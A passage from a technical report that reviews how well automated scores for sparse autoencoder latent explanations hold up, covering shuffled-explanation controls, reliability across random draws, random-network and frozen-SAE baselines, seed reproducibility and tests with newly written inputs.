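Swapping an explanation for another unit's and scoring the same passages again tests more directly whether the explanation matters. If the score hardly changes, it came from the passages and not from the explanation. Chen ran this shuffled-explanation control on 49 latents, using the new 64-token passages. Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, had an average correlation of 0.331 when given the real explanations and 0.013 when given the shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored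 0.194 and 0.019, so both models were using the explanations.

Chen also trained a small model to predict which tokens in Neuronpedia's stored passages were active. It scored 0.526 when trained with the explanations and 0.438 when trained without them, so it could get more than four fifths of its score from the passages alone.

Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about an explanation only if the scorer beats the best rule that uses no explanation when given the real explanation, but not when given the shuffled one. The first condition is strict, because a scorer could rely entirely on the explanation and still do worse than a rule that exploits a flaw in the items. The language models on Neuronpedia fail it, so 0.838 is not an impressive score on those items, though the models may still have used the explanations.

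The second condition is easy to meet because a shuffled explanation is usually about something quite different, so even a vague explanation can beat it. For a latent that is active only on quantities in recipes, "cooking" would do far better than "tax law". A harder control would use the explanation of a latent that is active on similar text.

### Did the cues affect published results?

Chen found little evidence that scorers use the number of marks as a cue. To do so, a language model would have to notice the pattern without being told which of its answers were right. Neither Gemini nor Llama was less likely to accept positives with as many marks as the negatives than other positives. When Chen gave Llama 3.1 70B the repaired items, its score of 0.861 changed by only 0.001.

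The evidence that models use the marked token's position is mixed. Neuronpedia's software marks the ninth token in almost all positives and almost no negatives. Gemini accepted the few positives without this mark 24 percentage points less often than the other positives in the same run. For Llama the difference was only 4 points, which could be chance. Gemini may have used the position, but the two groups contained different passages, so those without the mark may have been harder for it.

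Rankings may be sound even if all the scores are too high. Jev's scores for the 49 latents had a rank correlation of 0.73 between the stored passages and the new ones, and Chen's planned test did not show that the cue had changed the order. But the test may not have been sensitive enough to detect a change. Chen tried to check this by adding an artificial cue to the new passages, but the cue raised the scores while barely changing the ranking, so the check could not show whether the test would detect a reordering.

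Chen also reran a published comparison of two SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, in which the SAE with 131,000 latents had a fuzzing score of 0.76 and the one with 16,000 latents had a score of 0.73. With Llama as the scorer, repairing the marks changed the gap between them by only 0.004. However, the smaller SAE scored slightly higher in the rerun even before the repair, so the rerun did not reproduce the published order.

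Passage length affected Jev's scores, but centring the activation made almost no difference. With the same activations, Jev's average correlation was 0.084 higher on passages of 17 tokens than on passages of 64. Two papers that used different passage lengths could therefore report different scores for equally good explanations.

### Settings that researchers choose

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found that larger explainer and scorer models gave higher scores. Explanations written from top-activating examples were concise and specific but worked badly on weaker activations, while explanations written from the whole range of activations did better on average. A test that used only top-activating passages would have missed this difference.

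van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much such settings matter compared with the design of the SAE. They used SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and Apertus-8B, a much larger one, and aimed for about 250 latents in each experiment. They scored every explanation by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, with Gemini Flash as the scorer, and varied one setting at a time:

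- the corpus: the Pile (a mixture of sources), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or computer code
- the random draw of examples, with five draws of ten passages from the 100 that activated the latent most
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording of the explanation, either the original or one of three paraphrases

### Intraclass correlation

To see whether a test gives a latent the same score each time, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation (ICC). Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Here, the variance of interest is how much latents differ from each other, and the rest of the total is how much one latent's score varies between repetitions. If each latent has k scores, the simplest estimate is

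ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W)

where W is the variance of a single latent's scores, averaged over the latents, and B is k times the variance of the latents' average scores. The table shows three invented cases in which researchers score three latents on one draw and then on another.

| | First draw | Second draw: stable | Second draw: reordered | Second draw: all lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
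| Latent B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Latent C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| ICC with the first draw | | 0.95 | −0.11 | 0.23 |

In the stable case, the latents' averages are 0.85, 0.55 and 0.25, so B is 0.18, W is 0.005 and the ICC is 0.175/0.185, or 0.95. The reordered case has the same three scores in the second draw, so the average over the latents doesn't change, but the scores of individual latents are useless. Papers that report only the average would not show this.

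The ICC in the reordered case is slightly negative. Van der Ben and colleagues interpret negative values as less consistent than chance, but Liljequist and colleagues explain that the true value cannot be negative under the usual model. A negative result is a poor estimate of a value close to zero.

In the last case, every score falls by 0.4. The latents keep their order, but the ICC is only 0.23. Liljequist and colleagues therefore warn against this version of the ICC when a whole set of measurements may have shifted, and recommend also reporting a version that ignores such shifts, which would be 1 here.

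### How reliable the four tests were

The table shows the ICC for each test and setting, with Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second. By the usual convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
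| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Detection was the most reliable test overall, although its reliability was poor when the corpus or the draw changed. Fuzzing had poor reliability in every row, even when only the wording of the explanation changed, but it was the least unreliable of the four tests across draws. Simulation was reliable when the wording changed but had essentially no reliability across draws.

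On all five draws, the explainer described one latent in Pythia-160M in nearly the same words, as responding to algebraic equations. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. Since the explanation hardly changed, the difference must have come from the test passages. Similar explanations across draws therefore don't show that the score is stable, so the test still needs to be repeated.

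The simulation result needs some caution because the average score varied widely between the five draws. It was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 for Pythia-160M, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 for Apertus-8B. With about 240 latents, independent random choices for each latent would change the Pythia average by only about 0.02. Something about each draw must therefore have affected most of the latents, and in the same way for both models. One possible cause is that the software used the same random seed for every latent, and so picked passages with the same ranks in the same order.

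These shifts only partly explain the low ICC. Liljequist and colleagues' formula for the effect of such shifts, applied to the published averages and standard deviations, implies that ignoring them would raise the ICC for simulation on Pythia-160M from about zero to about 0.12, which is still poor. The test may also differ from the usual kind of simulation. van der Ben and colleagues define simulation as predicting each token's activation, but in the prompt they print, they ask for one number per passage.

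Fuzzing's poor results may also be specific to this experiment. Its average scores were mostly between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing, so there was little difference between latents for the ICC to detect. The language models on Neuronpedia did much better at fuzzing. Fuzzing also measured more than noise in the 2024 paper that introduced it, where its scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with people's ratings of 81 explanations, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

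### Steady averages and unsteady lists

One test in SAEBench scores each explanation on very few passages, so the score for a single latent is noisy. An SAE's average score can still be reliable, as it was in Chanin's five reruns of the test. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) used SAEBench's default settings, with 14 passages per latent. If the scorer's true accuracy on a latent is 85 per cent, its score has a standard error of almost 10 percentage points. Averaging over 1,000 latents reduces the standard error to about 0.3 points.

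Van der Ben and colleagues tested how such errors affect a list of the best latents by comparing the ten highest-scoring latents from one draw with the ten from another. They divided the number of latents on both lists by the number on at least one, then divided the result by the value expected for random lists. The final ratio, called lift, is 1 if the lists overlap no more than they would by chance.

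Across draws, the lift for simulation, meaning the overlap between top-ten lists relative to chance, was 0.8 on Pythia-160M and 1.0 on Apertus-8B. With 239 latents, two random lists of ten share 0.4 latents on average, so the ten best latents usually all changed from one draw to the next. The lift was 2.1 and 1.0 for detection and 1.7 and 2.2 for purity, none of them clearly better than chance. Fuzzing did better, at 6.2 and 4.5, but still only two or three of the ten latents stayed the same. When only the wording changed, about nine of the ten best latents by detection on Pythia-160M stayed on the list.

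Detection tested each latent on ten activating and ten random passages, so a single different answer changes a latent's score by 0.05. The standard deviation between latents was about the same size, so one answer could move a typical latent past many others. Using more test passages would reduce the effect of each answer.

If the errors on different draws are independent, the reliability of an average over m draws is

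m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

Detection on Pythia-160M had an ICC of 0.18 and would need about 14 draws to reach 0.75. Detection on Apertus-8B had an ICC of 0.07 and would need about 40. Running that many draws takes a lot of compute for every latent in a large SAE but is feasible for the few that a paper discusses in detail.

### Noise and real differences between corpora

A score that changes with the random draw is unreliable, since the choice of draw is arbitrary. If the score changes with the corpus, however, both results may be correct, because a latent could have a clear meaning in computer code and respond to an unrelated mixture of things in encyclopedia articles.

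Latents in this experiment varied in how stable they were across datasets. One had an explanation about bacteria and disease on the Pile (simulation score 0.87) and one about computer viruses on code (0.79), which suggests a broad concept of viruses and infection. Another had an explanation about products and services on the Pile (0.81) and one about disclosures and directives on Wikipedia (0.44). This latent may behave differently on Wikipedia, or the explainer may have happened to see unrepresentative passages.

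van der Ben and colleagues argue that much of the variation is noise, because the rankings disagreed even between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections. This is plausible, but changing the corpus also changes the passages, so the comparison always includes the noise of a new draw. A better design would repeat the draws within each corpus. If scores agreed well within a corpus but badly between corpora, the latents would depend on the domain. If they agreed equally badly in both cases, there would be no evidence of anything but noise.

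The researchers recommend repeating a test on several draws before interpreting its scores, and treating an ICC below 0.5 or a lift below 2 as a warning. They also recommend reporting the corpus, the explainer, how examples were chosen and the number of draws. Papers on topic models often left out similar details about their coherence scores.

### How much the design of the SAE matters

People often use these scores to decide which kind of SAE finds the most interpretable latents. Van der Ben and colleagues compared three SAE designs and estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the design and how much from the four settings. The design accounted for at most 3 per cent, except for detection on Apertus-8B, where it was 15 per cent. The draw alone accounted for about half of the variation in simulation scores and more than 60 per cent of the variation in purity scores.

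These percentages probably understate the importance of the design. They seem to count changes in the scores of individual latents, even when those changes cancel out in the average. For example, wording accounts for 57 per cent of the variation in fuzzing on Apertus-8B, although the average scores for the four wordings were all between 0.51 and 0.53. Researchers can follow one latent through different wordings, but a latent in one SAE has no exact counterpart in another, so the design can only show up as a difference between averages.

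When average scores are compared, however, the design mattered about as much as the corpus on Pythia-160M. Average simulation scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 across the three designs and from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four corpora. Average detection scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.68 across the designs and from 0.66 to 0.69 across the corpora. Only the draws produced much larger differences, and only for simulation and purity.

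The experiment gives good reason to distrust comparisons between papers that used different settings. Settings matter less when one paper tests several SAEs with the same settings, because a setting that raises every score equally doesn't affect the comparison. Such a paper would still need several draws, and it should use several tests because the SAE designs did not rank in the same order on every test.

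### Cues that are always present

Repeating a test under different settings can't reveal a cue that is there every time. Suppose a scorer in Neuronpedia's fuzzing test ignored the explanations and only counted marks. Its score for a latent would depend on the share of positives that had the same number of marks as the negatives. If this share were 5 per cent for one latent and 30 per cent for another, their scores would be 0.975 and 0.85. The shares would probably be similar on every draw, because they depend mainly on how each latent's activity is spread over neighbouring tokens.

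The ICC across draws would then be high, because scores would differ between latents but stay the same from draw to draw for each latent. Rewording the explanations or changing the explainer would have no effect, so the ICC for those settings would be 1. By the standards of van der Ben and colleagues, this would be the most reliable test. Scoring the same passages with another latent's explanation would reveal the problem, because the score would not change.

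## Comparing with random networks and random features

Giving the scorer another latent's explanation tests only whether the score depends on the explanation. To test whether the latent reflects anything the network learned, researchers repeat the evaluation on a network with random weights, or with an SAE whose own weights they have partly fixed at random values. If scores stay high in these tests, researchers cannot treat a high score as evidence that something was learned.

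### Null models

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many places without correcting for chance results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that finds an explanation in a system with no relevant mechanism. Correcting for the number of tests removes the simplest cases, but it does not help when an effect is far above chance and still no larger than in a randomised network.

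A randomised network used in this way is a null model, a comparison case in which there is nothing learned to find. Suppose that a researcher scores the real network and R null networks in the same way, and that b of the null networks score at least as high as the real one. The p-value is then

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

If none of 19 null networks reaches the real network's score, p is 1/20, or 0.05. A single random network can't give a p-value below 0.5, but it can show that a high score doesn't require learning.

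The choice of null model matters as much as the calculation. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies which concepts are represented in the activity of networks trained to solve equations from physics. Every concept in the study easily passed a comparison with its own values shuffled across the points at which the network computes its solution, because these networks compute smooth functions and shuffled values are not smooth. *PhysSAE* instead repeated the whole procedure, including training an SAE, on untrained networks and on networks trained for other equations. A result counted only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the results from those networks.

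A null model can also randomise one block of a network, to test whether that block matters, or randomly rotate the activations, to test whether individual neurons are special. A random network with the same architecture keeps the text and tokens but removes everything that training added, so it is the natural comparison for the claim that an SAE has found learned features.

### SAEs trained on random networks

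Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison with the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model first looks up an embedding for each token. Each layer then reads the token's current vector and adds something to it. The researchers trained SAEs on these vectors in five versions of each model:

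| Version | What is random | Same embedding each time a token appears? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Yes |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | All weights, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | Yes |
| Re-randomised, except embeddings | All weights except those that convert tokens to vectors and back | Yes |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training | Yes |
| Control | The embeddings, drawn afresh for every occurrence of a token | No |

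They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B both to write explanations and to take the fuzzing test, in which the model judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the explanation. The score was the probability that the model rated a correctly marked passage above a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

On the largest model, the results for the trained network and the randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Detection gave similar results. The pattern held when the researchers changed the number of latents or gave the SAEs ten times as much training data. On the smallest model, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, but the gap was smaller in larger models.

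A sample of 100 latents per network can reveal a large gap between two networks' average scores but not a small one. If the scores of individual latents have a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.02. The experiment therefore does not rule out a modest advantage from training.

The control makes the result more convincing. It uses the trained weights and the same software, but a token no longer has a consistent vector, so the latents have little connection to the text. If Llama had relied on a fixed cue in the test items, such as the position of the marks, it would probably have scored well on the control too. The high scores on random networks must therefore mostly come from real regularities in where the latents are active.

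### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues expected random networks to yield simpler latents than trained ones, and they used token entropy to check. For each latent, let p(v) be the share of its total activation that falls on token v in its top-activating examples. The entropy is

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

A latent that is active only on the token "tasks" has an entropy of zero, while one whose activity is spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.08.

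In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. Many latents in the randomised models were active on one or a few tokens, including "papers", "trainers" and "Christian". The explanations could make such latents sound more abstract than they were. One latent was active on "small" in all its top examples, but its explanation described adjectives about size. Another was active on "Stark" in all its top examples, in names such as Starkville and Tony Stark, but its explanation described people or entities with authority.

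High entropy alone does not mean that a latent is abstract. The control had high entropy throughout because its latents were active on an unexplained mix of tokens. Conversely, a latent that is active on "bank" only in the financial sense has zero entropy, even though the network must use context to tell the senses apart.

Entropy is more informative alongside the fuzzing score. In the randomised models, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse scores. The trained model also had latents with both high entropy and high scores. These latents were active on many different tokens, and their explanations still predicted where they were active. They are the experiment's best evidence that training added something an SAE can find.

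An average score can hide a trained network's abstract latents. Suppose that 80 per cent of the trained network's latents each respond to a single token and score 0.9, while the other 20 per cent are abstract and score 0.8. The average is 0.88. A random network would have the same average if 95 per cent of its latents each responded to a single token and scored 0.9, while the rest were meaningless and scored 0.5. The trained network could also have the lower average, since abstract latents are harder to describe.

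### Why a random network has interpretable latents

A random network does not erase its input. Suppose that a token's vector is a sum of two feature directions, x = 3d₁ + 2d₂. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = 3(Wd₁) + 2(Wd₂)

The directions have changed, but the strengths are still 3 and 2, so an SAE trained on the output can find latents with the same pattern of activity as before. The argument is only approximate for real layers, which also apply non-linear functions, but a token that always starts from the same vector will still tend to produce a recognisable pattern in the output.

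Random layers may also make activations look sparser than their inputs. Heap and colleagues built artificial data from 512 known directions in a 256-dimensional space, with about five active at a time, and compared it with Gaussian noise, which has no sparse structure. SAEs needed much less activity to represent the artificial data than to represent the noise equally accurately. This difference was much smaller after both had passed through a small random network, which suggests that the network made even the noise look somewhat sparse. The researchers do not know which of the two effects matters more in random language models.

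Two other experiments did find a clear difference between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that automatic interpretability scores distinguished trained single-layer language models from random ones. Using chess games as data, Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

The one-layer result fits Heap and colleagues' finding that the gap is larger in small models. They suggest that the data explain the difference for chess. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare and has a meaning of its own, so a latent that merely detects the word seems to represent a concept. A chess concept such as a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, depends on the arrangement of several pieces, so an SAE has no simple way to detect it in a network that only preserves its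 input. If this is right, random networks should look least interpretable on tests that depend on combinations of inputs.

### Freezing parts of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised the SAE instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- In the frozen-decoder SAE, every latent keeps the random decoder direction it started with, and only the encoder learns.
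- In the partly frozen SAE, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder is free.
- In the frozen-encoder SAE, the random directions that determine when latents respond stay fixed. The activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. To measure interpretability, they had GPT-4o mini explain 200 latents of each kind and take the detection test on 100 passages for each latent, half of which activated it.

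According to the abstract, the random baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability, scoring 0.87 against 0.90. The partly frozen SAE comes closest, with a score of 0.88 in the main text. The frozen-encoder SAE did much worse, and about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7. The interpretability scores come from a single training run.

The other headline figures do not all come from the same baseline either. These are the averages over three runs for one SAE design, BatchTopK:

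| | Ordinary | Partly frozen | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Sparse probing measures how well the single best latent can classify texts, for example as positive or negative reviews. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others. The abstract compares the ordinary SAE with the frozen decoder on probing (0.69) and with the partly frozen SAE on editing (0.73), but no single baseline matches the ordinary SAE on every measure.

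Korznikov and colleagues also made 30 comparisons on each measure, covering two SAE designs and three layers from two language models. The ordinary SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. Each SAE had only three runs, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the SAEs are equally good. But the differences in probing are often small, and there is good reason to distrust the probing score when a fully random decoder comes within 0.03 of a trained one.

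Causal editing scores are harder to interpret because they average how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing should score about 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE that explained none of the variance scored 0.485, while the ordinary SAE of the same design scored 0.527. The closeness of these scores is not very informative, because neither SAE does much better than making no edit. The comparison on the middle layer of Gemma is more informative, because both the ordinary and the partly frozen SAE score well above 0.5.

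### How random is the partly frozen SAE?

A cosine of at least 0.8 sounds like a tight limit, but it lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees. Let s be a latent's starting direction and t a feature's true direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The latent can move to

v = 0.8s + 0.6t

This vector also has length 1, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine with s is 0.8, so it satisfies the constraint, and its cosine with t is 0.6, up from zero before training.

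The vectors in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space are usually nearly perpendicular, with a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. But an SAE starts with many directions, and the closest of 73,728 random directions to a given target should have a cosine of about 0.09 with it. Moving that direction as far toward the target as the constraint allows raises the cosine to about 0.67.

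Korznikov and colleagues instead calculate that the probability of any starting direction having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The partly frozen SAE therefore almost certainly cannot match an arbitrary feature exactly, but its latents need not be nearly random, because a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.6 still points substantially towards its feature.

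However, a tighter limit lowered the scores less than one might expect. If a latent must keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, it can reach a cosine of only 0.31 with a target at right angles to that direction. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so partial alignment of the decoder cannot fully explain these scores. The researchers did not repeat the interpretability test with the tighter limits.

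The encoder matters more than the decoder in this interpretability test because it determines which passages activate a latent. An SAE with a random decoder can still learn an encoder that responds to recipes or legal language, in which case good scores for its latents are warranted. The frozen-encoder SAE is therefore the better null model, and it did clearly worse than the ordinary SAE.

Even so, 30 per cent of the frozen-encoder latents scored above 0.7. The most likely explanation, as in the BERT experiment, is that a trained network places similar texts close together, so a random direction with a high threshold will often pick out a group of them.

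### Known features and reconstruction

In the synthetic test from the start of this report, three SAE designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) found 7 to 9 per cent of the known features, though they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The fourth, TopK, found 43 per cent. The SAEs missed most of the features even though Korznikov and colleagues had given them exactly as many latents as there were features and the right level of sparsity, with about 20 active at a time.

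The distribution of frequencies explains much of this. The most common features were active in about 6 per cent of the samples and the rarest in about one in 300,000, with equal numbers in each tenfold range. The most common 9 per cent of features therefore accounted for about 59 per cent of all activity, and the most common 43 per cent for almost 99 per cent. An SAE loses very little accuracy by leaving out the rest, so training does little to make it find them.

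Rarity cannot fully explain the failures, because three designs also failed when all the features were equally common. They explained about 67 per cent of the variance, yet BatchTopK had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only three of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, so the task was possible. The researchers attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

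The synthetic features were independent of each other, unlike those in real networks, so these percentages do not estimate how much SAEs miss in language models. TopK's advantage did not appear in Gemma, where its frozen versions remained competitive with the ordinary version. The experiment also does not test interpretability, because the synthetic directions have no meaning.

### What the random baselines mean

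Interpretability scores fell almost to chance on the control with inconsistent embeddings, so they measure whether a latent's activity follows something describable in the text. But they miss differences that other measures detect, such as the differences in token entropy. Heap and colleagues also found that SAEs on Pythia-1B with very few latents got similar interpretability scores to much larger ones, despite clearly worse reconstruction.

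The scores may instead be correct, because random networks preserve interpretable structure from their input. A latent that is active on "small" wherever the word appears has a clear meaning, and a person who knows that meaning can predict its activity. It would then be a mistake to treat the latent as a discovery about what the network learned. Of this report's four claims, coherence and prediction can hold even when use does not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this kind of error as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim.

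This second explanation fits the evidence from random networks better. It also accounts for the differences in entropy and the chess result, which a general failure of the scores would not explain. Heap and colleagues similarly conclude that SAEs on trained models may well find learned features, but that a high average score is not enough to show that they have.

The network behind the frozen SAEs was trained, so their interpretable latents may reflect things the network learned. But the high scores don't show that the SAE has found the directions the network uses. A researcher who wants to claim both needs comparisons with a random network and with a restricted SAE.

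These baselines would be more useful if trained latents were compared with similar random ones. Trained latents that are active on many different tokens could be compared with random latents of similar entropy, which would keep easy single-token latents from dominating the average. For a single-token latent, a simpler baseline is a rule that predicts activity whenever the token appears. If the explanation does no better than this rule, its score is not evidence that the network uses context.

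### Training again with another seed

If an SAE finds the network's true features, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed for the starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximise total similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

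Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Pythia-160M shared only 42 per cent of their latents, and SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Among nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with more latents. SAEs trained with a penalty on activity were more consistent than those with a fixed number of active latents.

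Latents that appeared in more SAEs had higher detection scores on average, but some that appeared in fewer also scored well. One that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases scored 0.865, although the latent paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. So a good score does not show that another training run would find the same latent, and a single SAE misses many interpretable latents.

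*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* extended the test to 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, the researchers counted how many of the other SAEs had a latent with a similar decoder direction. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of them. Roughly half of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and roughly a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

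The unstable latents tended to respond to spelling. Among latents with reasonably good explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of explanations for unstable latents and 11 per cent for stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4 and 32 per cent. Removing unstable latents harmed the reconstruction and the network's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their lower activity.

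An unstable latent may still reflect real structure in the network. If several features lie in the same plane, an SAE can describe that plane with different pairs of directions. The researchers built a synthetic example in which 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 shared a plane. The first 80 reappeared almost every time, and the other 20 only about a quarter of the time, but the SAEs kept finding much the same plane. In GPT-2, the unstable latents of different SAEs also occupied similar regions of the space. For such latents, the region may be a real property of the network even though the individual directions are arbitrary.

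The amount of training data also affects which latents an SAE learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. By Paulo and Belrose's criterion, BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B shared 2 per cent of their latents with the large-data SAE after 5 million tokens, 17 per cent after 25 million and 29 per cent after 50 million. Interpretability scores showed no such trend. In one series of SAEs with a penalty on activity, the average score was 0.703 with 5 million tokens and 0.712 with 500 million.

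Even these low percentages may be too high. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples occupy the same position in both SAEs' lists of latents. That would hardly ever happen by chance, so the SAEs probably started from the same random weights, and some of the similarity may come from those weights.

Reproducibility also separates trained networks from random ones, while detection scores may not. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that the share of stable latents fell sharply in SAEs trained on a random GPT-2, but some of those SAEs still had high detection scores. Those scores are less surprising given the test the paper describes. It uses 14 passages per latent, only two of them random, so a scorer that accepted every passage could get about 0.86.

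The random network may still have had structure to find, despite the collapse in stability. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had 16,384 latents, so an SAE could not give every token its own latent. Different runs may have learned latents for different tokens or groups of tokens, each of them interpretable. Training SAEs with more latents than there are tokens in the vocabulary would test this explanation.

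## Testing features with new inputs and interventions

Most tests of a feature use existing examples. Researchers can also write new inputs that fit a unit's apparent meaning and check whether the unit is active on them, which tests prediction and sensitivity. To test how the network uses the unit, they can change the unit's activity and observe the effect on the output.

### Writing inputs that fit an explanation

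*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports an audit of the explanations that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The researchers drew 300 neurons at random from about 1,700 whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8, roughly the best 0.6 per cent. They built two sets of sentences for each neuron:

1. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each one into a sentence. The explanation is wrong about a phrase if the neuron is not active on it.
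2. The researchers searched a large collection of text for phrases on which the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each phrase fitted the explanation. The explanation has missed any phrase that does not fit.

The researchers checked the sentences by hand and removed the ambiguous ones. On average, a neuron was active on 64 per cent of the phrases that fitted its explanation (a precision of 0.64), and 50 per cent of the phrases that activated it fitted the explanation (a recall of 0.50). The average F1 score was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's explanations contained real information, but many were only partly right. For example, a neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

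The new F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation scores. This suggests that simulation scores cannot be used to identify which of the highest-scoring explanations are accurate. The scores may still be useful for comparing explanations across a wider range, which this test did not cover. All 300 neurons had original scores between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation.

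An explanation that is too broad can still get a high simulation score, because the original test used only top-activating and random passages. In the paper's example, a neuron is active on "2000" but not on "2001", and the explanation is "years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", a test with five random passages will miss the mistake 99.5 per cent of the time. If the test phrases come from the explanation instead, half of them contain "2001" and don't activate the neuron, so precision is 0.5.

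The new test has its own bias, because it gives "2001" and "2000" equal weight regardless of how often each appears in ordinary text. Vague wording also causes some of the errors. More than 30 per cent of GPT-4's explanations for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta.

Liu and colleagues test explanations of SAE latents on harder inputs. A language model writes prompts that fit the explanation and near misses that fall just outside it. An explanation passes if the latent is active on at least 80 per cent of the fitting prompts and inactive on at least 80 per cent of the near misses. For a latent that is active on pets, "animals" would fail because the latent is inactive on prompts about flamingos, and "dogs" would fail because the latent is active on near misses about cats.

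In this method, a language model also uses the test results to revise the explanation, up to ten times. This raised the average score for 100 latents from 82.1 to 91.4 per cent. Some of the increase may come from keeping the best of several attempts, so a final test on fresh prompts would give a fairer estimate.

### Sensitivity without an explanation

If a latent is inactive on a text that fits its explanation, either the latent or the explanation may be at fault. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* describes a test that avoids this ambiguity by leaving out the explanation:

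1. Collect 15 short activating examples, ten of them top-activating.
2. Show them to GPT-4.1 mini and have it write ten new texts of the same kind.
3. Compute the share of the new texts on which the latent is active.

In early trials, adding a written explanation to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some explanations were too general.

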